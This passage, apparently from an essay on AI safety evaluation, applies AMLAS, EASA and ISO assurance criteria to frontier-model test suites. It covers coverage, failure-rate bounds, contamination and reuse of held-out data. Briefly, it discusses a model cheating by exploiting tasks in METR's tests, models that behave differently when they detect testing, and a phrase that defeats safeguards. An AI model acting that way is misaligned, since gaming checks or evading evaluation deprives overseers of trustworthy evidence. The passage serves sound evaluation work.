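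A better scoring program wouldn't settle how to score cheating, because people can agree on everything the model did and still disagree about the score. The right score depends on the safety claim, just as the answer to the similar question about the pedestrian's position depended on the hazard. If the claim is that the model can't do a month of honest engineering work, cheating should count as a failure. If the claim is that it can't break into computer systems, marking a successful exploit as a failure would discard some of the best evidence against the claim. The exploit shows skill at finding and using weaknesses, though it doesn't show that the model could have done the assigned task. A developer should therefore derive the rule for cheating from the threat model before running the test, record each exploit as a separate result, and publish the alternative scores, as METR did.

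With that addition, the accuracy requirement meets all four conditions for tasks with a verifiable outcome. It concerns individual tasks and their scoring, so it doesn't need an operating domain, and AMLAS's rule applies with little change. Outsiders who can see the tasks can check them, though checking them well may take six engineers per problem. Widely used suites have failed such checks, and correcting them removes errors that could hide a dangerous ability. The requirement is weaker where people or other models grade open-ended answers, such as a plan for an attack that nobody will carry out. Evaluators can have several specialists grade each answer and settle their disagreements, as the retinal specialists did, but they can't compare the final grade with what would have happened.

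## How much of the range of use does a test suite cover?

A test suite can leave out most of what people do with the model even if every task in it is realistic and correctly scored. The completeness requirement addresses this. Hawkins and colleagues judge completeness against measurable dimensions of the operating domain, meaning things that vary there and could affect the model's output. For a model that estimates the life expectancy of patients with liver failure, one dimension is blood bilirubin level, and the data must include patients across the range from 5.13 to 32.49. Anyone can check that by sorting one column of a spreadsheet, but the check is harder when several dimensions vary at once.

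The 2025 version of AMLAS no longer requires verification data to be complete. An inability argument still requires complete data, because if a model shows a dangerous ability only in one language or with one tool, anyone who tries that language or tool can use that ability.

### Counting road signs

In one of AMLAS's examples, a system sorts road signs into 43 classes. The team divides the day into seven periods and the weather into seven kinds: clear, and light or heavy rain, fog and snow. Something may also hide up to 70 per cent of the sign, which the team records in eight steps from 0 to 70. The number of possible combinations, or cells, is

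43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856.

The team then looks for cells without a picture. It might have no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues concede that teams can't fill every cell for most practical systems, so they ask for evidence of where the gaps are and why they don't make the system unsafe. The team might argue that it has a picture of the same sign half hidden in light rain at noon, and that the detector does equally well on other signs at both times of day. An assessor can dispute that argument because the team has identified the gap. EASA similarly suggests that the applicant divide the input space into boxes and count the data points in each.

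The number of cells depends on how the team divides each dimension. The amount of a sign that is hidden varies continuously, so the team has to round it to fixed steps, and Hawkins and colleagues want an argument for the steps chosen. The seven periods of the day go straight from noon to late afternoon, so a picture taken at two o'clock has no obvious place. Adding a dimension multiplies the count. Including five levels of dirt on the camera lens, for example, would raise the total to 84,280 cells.

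Engineers usually reduce the number of tests with combinatorial testing. The most common form is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from different dimensions to occur together in at least one test. Each picture shows one sign at one level of concealment, so the team needs at least 43 × 8 = 344 pictures, about 2 per cent of the number needed to test every combination. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 2,408 pictures. Borg and colleagues used combinatorial testing to choose SMIRK's braking scenarios.

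Pairwise testing works well when most faults depend on only one or two conditions. If a detector fails whenever a stop sign is half hidden, a pairwise test set will include a picture that reveals the fault. The set may miss a fault that appears only when the sign is half hidden in heavy snow at night.

### The same count for a language model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful help, and lists six dimensions. The six below are invented for illustration, and another team could choose others.

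| Dimension | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | 20 | Fraud, breaking into a network |
| Language | 10 | English, Kiswahili |
| Input type | 4 | Typed text, a photograph |
| Tool setting | 5 | No tools, web search, a command line |
| Conversation length | 6 | One message, more than 50 messages |
| Style of request | 8 | A direct question, role-play |

These make 20 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 8 = 192,000 cells. Pairwise coverage needs at least 200 tests, because every harm must appear in every language. However, 200 tests leave at least 99.9 per cent of the cells empty. They also leave most of the 11,132 three-way combinations untested. Each test contains 20 of these combinations, so 200 tests can cover at most 4,000, or 36 per cent.

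Suppose the model helps with a break-in only when the user writes in Kiswahili, gives it access to a command line and has already exchanged more than 50 messages with it. A pairwise suite will test every pair of these conditions, but it may do so in three separate tests, all of which the model would pass because none combines all three conditions.

A pairwise suite is also less informative about a language model than about ordinary software, which usually gives the same result for the same input. A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, and each cell contains many ways to word the request. One test per pair can therefore miss a failure even in a cell it covers.

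AMLAS's rule about justifying gaps is hard to follow at this scale. A developer can't write 191,800 separate explanations, so it would have to justify empty cells in groups. Some groups are easy to justify leaving empty, such as single-message conversations in a style that depends on gaining the model's trust gradually, but others need evidence. A developer that leaves out nine languages because it believes the model's safeguards work the same way in all of them should have tests that show this.

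### Dimensions that nobody listed

Road engineers can list the main dimensions with some confidence, because a public authority decides which signs exist and the effects of light and weather on a camera are well understood. But the list can still grow, as when Paterson and colleagues included glare and damaged signs in their 2025 road-sign example, neither of which is a dimension in the 2021 count. EASA also says that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

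For open-ended text, nearly everything is like the background. A harmful request can be written as a poem, a cipher, a question about history or a bug report, and nobody knows how many other disguises would work. Requests within one listed category can also differ in important ways. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ghosh and colleagues in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as operational planning and role-play.

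Leaving out a dimension does not lower the coverage figure. Suppose the developer of the invented suite forgot to distinguish ordinary customers, curious amateurs and determined attackers. Adding that distinction would triple the number of cells to 576,000. Yet the original 200 tests could have achieved full pairwise coverage without it, and the minimum number of tests needed with it is still 200. The MLEAP project's methods for checking completeness don't solve this problem either. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024) reports that none of them is enough alone.

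#### Hazard taxonomies

One remedy is to measure coverage against a list that somebody else wrote. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted how many questions in six public benchmarks tested each capability and behavioural tendency named in the EU's Code of Practice. Of the 194,955 questions, more than 100,000 were counted as tests for false statements, because a wrong answer is a false statement. Only 31 concern offensive cyber abilities, and 17 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None concern evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

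Most of these are general-purpose benchmarks, not the suites that developers build to test for dangerous capabilities, so a count of zero doesn't mean that developers never test for those things. The counts for rare categories are also the least certain. A language model assigned the labels, and Prandi and colleagues compared its labels with experts' labels on 597 questions. The model found so few questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that a sample of that size would probably contain none.

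An outside taxonomy makes it harder for a developer to leave out an inconvenient harm, but it contains only the hazards its writers thought of and may not describe how requests for the same harm vary. It can also produce high totals from weak evidence. Prandi and colleagues count 9,502 questions in the six benchmarks as testing the handling of several kinds of input, such as pictures and sound, but most of these questions only describe something visual in words. They also put coverage of "harmful manipulation" at 88.2 per cent, almost entirely because they count questions about bias and false statements as covering it.

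#### Logs and incident reports

Developers can look for missing dimensions in what people actually do. Usage logs may reveal languages, file types or styles of request that the team never considered, and they show which cells are busiest. Yu and colleagues combine an older Anthropic model's refusal rates with the frequency of each subject in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. Sexual content was also about 120 times as common in the conversations. Multiplying each subject's frequency by the share of requests not refused gives an estimated exposure of about 1 query in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The figure printed in the paper for sexual content is lower and does not follow from its own formula.)

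This helps a developer decide where to add tests for common harms, but not for rare catastrophic ones. Incident reports can add cases that developers can't identify from the logs, but someone must first suffer or narrowly avoid the harm, connect it with the model and report it.

#### Estimating what is still unseen

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. In the Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen is roughly

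P(unseen) ≈ n₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. To see why, remove one observation at random and ask whether its type still appears among the rest. It will be missing only if that observation was the sole example of its type, which happens n₁ times in N.

Suppose reviewers sort 10,000 attempts to get round a model's safeguards and find 180 techniques, 60 of them only once. An estimated 0.6 per cent of attempts (60 / 10,000) would then use a technique outside the list. If people made a million attempts a month, about 6,000 would use a technique the developer had never examined. A developer could keep adding techniques to the suite until this estimate fell below a level set in advance.

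The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort the attempts. If they merged the 180 techniques into 20 broad ones, and only one of those appeared just once, the estimate from the same attempts would be 0.01 per cent. The estimate also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, which may stop being true when a more capable model is released or someone posts a new trick online. The sample also leaves out attempts that the reviewers failed to recognise. The method estimates how often unseen techniques will occur but doesn't estimate how much damage they could do.

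### What published benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them, or 81 per cent, test only known risks with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already understand. Of the remaining seven, five test for problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety risks, and two look for behaviour nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues regard these counts as indicative because people judged which group each benchmark belonged to.

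In 68 per cent of the benchmarks, the model receives one message and gives one answer. In the invented suite, these benchmarks would fill only one of the six levels of conversation length, and listing harms in more detail would not fill the other five. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts across 44 unsafe categories, with 20 linguistic variations to test the effects of language and format. An outsider can count the cells formed by these two dimensions, category and linguistic variation, but neither concerns tools or long conversations.

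Benchmarks can also cluster in one part of a category. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 benchmarks against a list of risks and finds nine that mainly address the safety of several AI agents working together. All nine run in isolated test environments with restricted tools, so none covers agents with wide access to real systems.

The word "safety" causes a similar problem. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a carefully made Kiswahili resource that tests for fraud and leaks of personal data. A reader might conclude that someone has evaluated safety in Kiswahili, but the resource covers none of the study's six categories, which include hate speech and self-harm. A table showing the harms tested in each language, instead of just a list of languages, would prevent that mistake.

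### The longest tasks in METR's suite

METR's time-horizon suite has an unusually clear main dimension, the time a skilled person would need for each task. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest, so even on this dimension the positions of most long tasks are uncertain.

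METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond them, where there is little or no data to fix its position. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that limit.

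Adding long tasks reduced the uncertainty in the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimates themselves also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation, with a smaller effect from new testing software. The choice of tasks, like the rule for scoring cheating, can therefore determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold. METR concludes that it needs to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure, which is close to EASA's demand for a defined ODD.

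Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A suite with many tasks between two and 30 minutes long covers less of the range of difficulty than their lengths suggest.

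Tasks also vary in ways other than length. The original tasks all came from software and research, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes as an important limitation. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A suite of only tasks that a program can score would not have revealed this weakness.

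### A published list with known gaps

METR's experience supports keeping the completeness requirement in a weaker form. METR had published the range of its tasks, how many were long, and the limits on their subject matter, so outsiders could tell which results to distrust and METR could see what to add. For a frontier suite, the rule could read: "The developer must publish the dimensions along which the tests vary, the number of tests at each level and for each pair of levels, the groups of combinations it left untested and why, and any dimensions it knows it omitted."

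This would require most benchmark designers to do more than they do now. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed state which risks they leave out. An auditor could check the counts in an afternoon. An English-only suite would fail if it were offered as evidence about users worldwide. Publishing the full list might show attackers what nobody has tested, so for severe harms the developer could give the detailed list to an external evaluator and publish a summary.

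The weaker rule meets the first two conditions for meaningful application, since a developer can state it and an outsider can check it. It meets the third only in part, because a bad suite can fail if it neglects a listed dimension, but a developer can avoid failing by listing fewer dimensions. Suppose a team runs 9,600 tests in English, each in a different cell of the invented suite, so that the tests fill 5 per cent of the 192,000 cells. If the team deletes language from its list, 19,200 cells remain and the same tests fill half of them.

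That is the basis of the objection that such lists give false comfort. A coverage table with few empty cells looks complete, and readers may forget that somebody chose the rows and columns. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create "a false sense of security", and a coverage table could make that worse by making a narrow suite look rigorously engineered. A score without a table carries the same risk, though, and gives a sceptical reader nothing specific to challenge.

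To reduce the danger, the developer should take the dimensions from the threat model and an outside taxonomy, and let someone who isn't on the test team add to them before testing starts. It should also report counts and named gaps instead of a single coverage percentage, because nobody knows the true denominator. Even then, meeting the rule adds less confidence for a language model than for a road-sign detector, because an attacker may need only one condition that isn't on the list.

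## What failure rate can a test result support?

A test suite can cover every listed combination of conditions and still give a misleading failure rate, because the overall rate depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluators included. A developer may claim that a model gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations based on only a few hundred test conversations. Whether the results support that claim depends on how the evaluators chose the tests, how many they ran and how similar the tests are.

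### Hard cases and everyday cases

According to Issue 02 of EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a data set is representative if its items are sampled independently from the input space and in the right proportions. For measurable parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests comparing the proportions in the data with the expected ones, using standard statistical tests like chi-square. A developer could run the same tests on the languages or subjects in an evaluation suite.

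AMLAS treats equal numbers of each kind as the ideal. It gives the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6 per cent of the data came from men. Those data would be representative of a hospital where 93.6 per cent of patients were men. But a test set of 1,000 patients would then include only 64 women, which might be too few to show whether the model works for them.

The two requirements conflict when evaluators deliberately overrepresent hard cases in a test suite. In the hospital example, where a frontier model drafts discharge letters, suppose evaluators check 1,000 letters and concentrate on the kinds most likely to contain a dangerous error.

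| Type of letter | Share of letters in use | Letters tested | Dangerous errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| More than ten medicines | 8% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Patient who has been in intensive care | 2% | 400 | 80 | 20% |

The suite has found 102 errors for the developer to study, but its overall error rate of 10.2 per cent is far too high as an estimate for the hospital. To correct it, the evaluators multiply each error rate by that type's share of real letters and add the results:

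0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.017, or 1.7 per cent.

Reweighting removes the distortion, but the estimate is less precise than one from a representative sample of the same size. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for 1,000 letters chosen at random. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary letters, which make up 90 per cent of use but only a fifth of the tests. A random sample would give a less precise error rate for intensive-care letters, because it would include only about 20 of them, with perhaps four errors.

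The calculation also requires an accurate share for each type of letter. If intensive-care letters made up 10 per cent of the total and ordinary ones 82 per cent, the same test results would imply an error rate of 3.2 per cent. The hospital can find these shares by counting its letters, but the developer of a public chat service can't count the requests that a new model will attract. Reweighting also can't account for a type of request that is missing from the test suite.

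### A run without failures

Suppose that a model passes n independent, representative tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A run of 300 clean prompts therefore supports a failure rate below 1 per cent. On a service with a million requests a day, a rate just below 1 per cent would mean nearly 10,000 failures daily. To support a rate below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 prompts with no failures, or about 470,000 with one failure.

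The most common formula for a confidence interval can't be used when a test finds no failures. It takes the standard error to be √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, so the interval has zero width whether the evaluators ran three tests or 300. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

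Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The 3/n rule comes from a third method, the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider wider than necessary. The extra width is acceptable in a safety claim and makes little difference here. For 300 prompts with no failures, the one-sided exact interval and a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely both give an upper bound of 0.99 per cent. Software that reports a two-sided exact interval gives 1.2 per cent, because it splits the 5 per cent between the two ends.

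### Three hundred prompts from 30 templates

The 3/n rule assumes independent tests, but developers often write prompts by changing the details of a template. If a model refuses to help break into a bank's network, it will probably also refuse to help break into a hospital's, so the second prompt adds less information than a new kind of request would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For groups of m items, with a correlation of ρ between the results in the same group, it is

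design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose that 300 prompts come from 30 templates, with 10 prompts each and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. If every prompt from a template always gave the same result, the suite would provide as much information as 30 independent prompts, and the bound would be nearly 10 per cent.

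A developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same. It has to come from an earlier model that failed some of the tests, or from a cautious assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouping on three public benchmarks using Anthropic's models:

- On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large.
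- On MGSM, which translates each school mathematics problem into several languages, it made the standard error 1.88 times as large.
- On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

The design effect is the square of these ratios, so it was about 9.3 for DROP, 3.5 for MGSM and 1.2 for RACE-H. MGSM's 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. A design effect of 5.5 is therefore plausible for a templated safety suite, but using that figure would require examining the suite first.

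Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and shows that repeating tasks removes at most two-thirds of the variance in the average score. In that example, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks give an average about as precise as one attempt at each of 75 tasks. An evaluator who wants a more precise average should usually write more tasks, although repeated attempts still help show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

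Miller recommends standard errors that account for groups of tasks. Bowyer and colleagues found that even these give intervals that are too narrow in small evaluations, and they prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own difficulty. This affects many frontier suites, which may contain only a few dozen tasks because expert-written tasks are expensive.

### How often evaluators report uncertainty

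Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that the AI industry usually highlighted the best score without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception in giving confidence intervals, but Miller argued that the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored how questions were grouped.

Reporting confidence intervals is still uncommon. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites an earlier review in which only 16 per cent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. That figure covers research papers, so it doesn't show how often developers give intervals in their own safety reports. Proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the American standards agency, now call for evaluators to report confidence intervals.

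An interval can change a safety decision. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can complete 80 per cent of a certain kind of task, and the model completes 36 out of 50, or 72 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 58 to 83 per cent, so the model's true success rate could be above the threshold. The developer should compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval.

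Many evaluations also use a language model to grade the answers, which adds error that the usual interval doesn't account for. These judges can be systematically biased, for example towards long or confident answers. Arawjo found that statistical tests on the judges' raw scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false findings was highest when the judge's agreement with human graders was "almost perfect", so high agreement doesn't make the raw scores safe to use.

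Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human grades to estimate and correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge finds failures in 2 per cent of 10,000 answers. People grade a random 500 of those answers and find failures in 3 per cent, while the judge found failures in 2 per cent of the same 500. In its simplest form, the method adds the difference of one percentage point to the judge's overall figure, giving an estimate of 3 per cent. The confidence interval must also allow for the uncertainty in this correction, which depends heavily on the 500 human grades.

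Even a correctly calculated interval accounts only for the sources of error included in the calculation. For example, testing GPT-5.6 Sol on more tasks would have narrowed METR's interval but would not have settled how to score the model's cheating.

### Bounds that depend on the size of the model

EASA wants something more ambitious than an interval around a test score. Under objective LM-04, applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. A bound takes the form

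P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap allowed and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, an applicant who measures an error rate of 3 per cent in development can be 95 per cent confident that the rate in operation will be below 5 per cent.

The classic bounds use the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of a given type could label in every possible way. A type of model with a high VC dimension can fit almost any training data, including accidental patterns, so good performance on those data is weak evidence. In the version that EASA gives, with N training examples and VC dimension d,

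gap < √((d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N).

With a million training examples and a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound limits the gap between error on the training data and error on new data to about 9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. With a VC dimension of 100,000, the limit is 55 points. For neural networks, such measures of complexity grow with the number of parameters, and large language models have billions. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds for deep learning often put the maximum error rate above 100 per cent. Researchers call these bounds vacuous because they are true of any model.

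EASA concedes that generalisation bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. The MLEAP Consortium lists misunderstanding these bounds as a common pitfall in development, since some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation.

#### Tighter bounds since 2025

Researchers have obtained tighter bounds for language models by compressing them, since a model described in fewer bits can memorise fewer chance patterns in its training data. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that earlier bounds of this kind may not hold for the uncompressed models. One such bound applied to a version of LLaMA2 with its parameters stored at only two bits of precision. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of optimised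 prompts instead.

The most useful advance for developers may be by Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They took a model with four billion parameters and trained it on problems whose answers a program can check. They then transferred what it had learned to a second copy that could change only a few numbers, and rounded those numbers to save more space. Apart from smaller terms, the penalty in their bound is

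√(C × log 2 / 2m),

where C is the size of the compressed change in bits and m is the number of training problems. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, a change of 1,000 bytes would cost about 8 percentage points. A change of a million bytes would cost nearly 250 points, which would make the bound useless.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the compressed model's measured accuracy. That is an improvement, but the gap is still far too large to support a failure rate of one in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed enough without losing performance.

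Other bounds are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the prediction error of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The bound is not vacuous, since random guessing would score 15.62 bits, but it is only slightly better than guessing and about twice the measured error of 7.37 bits.

#### Testing without learning theory

A developer with a good test set can avoid most of this difficulty. EASA allows applicants to use bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the model's complexity, although these bounds require a large test set in addition to the training data. One standard bound limits the gap to √(log(1/δ) / 2n), or about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 tests. The 3/n rule is tighter when there are no failures. Both apply to a network of any size, provided that nobody used the test items to train or choose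 the model.

All these calculations assume that test items and operational inputs come from the same distribution. Zhu and colleagues state that their main bounds do not hold if deployment differs from training, unless the developer has labelled examples from the new setting. The hospital's figures would no longer apply if it opened a children's ward. A frontier model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested breaks the assumption even if the test requests are typical of those in operation.

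### Claims that are not about rates

The representativeness requirement applies almost unchanged to frontier suites that measure refusal rates, factual error rates or the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks, provided that the developer can describe the population of requests. An auditor can compare the suite with usage records, check the weights and recalculate the interval. A suite with the wrong proportions of requests fails the requirement unless the developer reweights it.

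An inability argument claims that a model can't do something, so a low failure rate does little to support it when attackers can keep trying. After 300 clean prompts, the developer can't rule out a failure rate just below 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To limit an attacker with 200 attempts to a 5 per cent chance of success, the developer would have to show a failure rate below about one in 3,900, which takes nearly 12,000 clean tests.

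Even that calculation assumes that attackers choose prompts at random from the same population as the testers, whereas attackers look for prompts that work. Suppose one odd phrase always defeats a model's safeguards but occurs in only one in ten million ordinary requests. A representative test of 300,000 requests would have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. The developer could then truthfully report a failure rate below one in 100,000, even though anyone who learned the phrase could get round the safeguards every time.

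The calculation becomes more relevant if the developer counts attackers instead of prompts. Thirty red-teamers working independently count as 30 trials, even if they send 10,000 prompts between them. If all 30 fail, the upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed is nearly 10 per cent. That is a much weaker claim than "the model cannot do it", but it concerns the relevant event, which is an attacker succeeding. The bound is valid only if the red-teamers resemble the attackers in the threat model in skill, time and tools, and don't all try the same few ideas.

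Some safety objectives are rates too low to measure by testing. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, sets a limit of one in ten million a year for a mass-casualty event. By the 3/n rule, supporting that limit from experience alone would take about 30 million independent years without such an event. The developer has to break the objective down into claims about what attackers need, what the model can do and which safeguards would stop an attack. Only some of those claims will be about rates.

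## Is the verification data independent of the developer and the model?

A measured failure rate means little if the developer used the test items to train or choose the model, so safety engineers have rules about who holds verification data and who may see it. Frontier developers have trouble following such rules because they train models on text from much of the public web and write many of their own tests.

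### Who may see the test data

AMLAS keeps two sets of data out of training because developers use the first, the internal test data, to improve the model. In one of its examples, the developers find that a model does badly on internal test images taken in bright sunlight, so they collect more sunny images. That is a proper use of internal test data, but a good score on the internal test images then provides little evidence about problems the developers haven't noticed. The verification data, which stay hidden from the developers, can still reveal those problems.

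AMLAS also requires evidence that the verification data was kept from the developers. The verification team logs the steps it took to do this, and the safety case uses the log to support a separate claim that verification was independent. An assessor can reject that claim if the log is poor, even when the test results are excellent.

Verification should be more independent when a failure could do more harm. For a medical model, the team might start by taking verification data from different hospitals. For a more critical model, the verification engineers may also need to belong to a different team or organisation.

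EASA similarly asks for stricter independence of the test set as criticality rises. In addition to its rule against shared data points, it says that changing the data or the training after a bad result "may invalidate the test data set", and the applicant may have to build a new one.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a section on re-training, re-validation and re-approval after release, when a team will be tempted to reuse its old tests. It extends an older standard, ISO 26262, which grades how independent a reviewer must be. The lowest binding grade requires a different person to do the review. The next requires a reviewer from a different team who reports to a different manager. The highest requires the reviewer to be independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority over release. An evaluation team that reports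 to the executive who sets a model's launch date would not meet the highest grade.

### Test items in the training data

A developer can break EASA's rule against shared data points unintentionally if the web pages it collects for training include a published benchmark and online discussions of its answers. Researchers call this contamination. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. The benchmark's tasks come from public code, so the fixes were online before the benchmark existed.

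If a model has memorised a share c of the test items and succeeds on a share p of the others, then

observed score = c + (1 − c)p.

A model that can solve half of all new coding tasks but remembers the answers to 20 tasks in a test of 100 will score 60 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Refusal scores can be inflated in the same way. A model that refuses 90 per cent of new harmful requests, but has learned to refuse the particular requests that make up 40 per cent of the test, will score 94 per cent.

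The coding error makes the model look more capable than it is, while the refusal error makes it look safer. Contamination therefore threatens an inability argument less than a claim about good behaviour, because memorised answers raise a score that the developer wants to be low. A developer who knows that a suite is contaminated can still use that as an excuse to dismiss a worrying score. A developer might also use the suite's questions to decide which dangerous documents to remove from the training data. The model would then do badly on those questions while keeping related knowledge that an attacker could use.

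The size of the effect varies between models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 1,200 new problems written to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some model families did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger gaps. Many frontier models showed little sign of the effect. But school arithmetic is easy for those models, so they had little need to remember answers, and the result may not carry over to tasks at the limit of their abilities.

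Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly because developers don't publish their training data. A developer who searches for exact copies of test questions will miss translations and paraphrases. Some benchmark authors put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove the files, but this works only if people who copy the questions also copy the string.

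### Fifty versions and one test set

A test set can lose its value even if no item ever enters the training data. Imagine a developer who needs a filter that catches at least 90 per cent of harmful requests and who checks every version on the same 200 requests. None of the versions is good enough, because each would catch only 85 per cent of such requests in use. A single version has about a 2.5 per cent chance of catching 180 or more of the 200 by luck. If the developer tries 50 versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

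1 − 0.975<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.72.

The developer then releases the version that passed. On 200 fresh requests, it would have the same 2.5 per cent chance as before.

Real versions of a filter are similar, so they tend to be lucky on the same requests, and the true chance would be lower than 72 per cent. But a real team also learns from each result. If version 12 does badly on requests in Spanish, the team changes version 13 to handle them better. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because the choice of what to test next depends on earlier results from the same data. It can happen even if nobody sees an individual item, because a manager who hears only the score for each category can still steer training towards this particular test.

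In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how reusing held-out data can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 columns of random numbers and gave each row a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50 per cent on new data. A simulated analyst kept the columns that seemed related to the label in both the training data and the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of those columns scored about 63 per cent on the held-out data, because the analyst had used that data to choose the columns, even though the classifier was not fitted to it.

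#### The reusable hold-out

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, in which a program stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

- The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a certain version of a model is.
- The program works out the answer twice, on the training data and on the held-out data.
- If the answers are close, the program returns the one from the training data. The analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data except that the two agree.
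- If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data.

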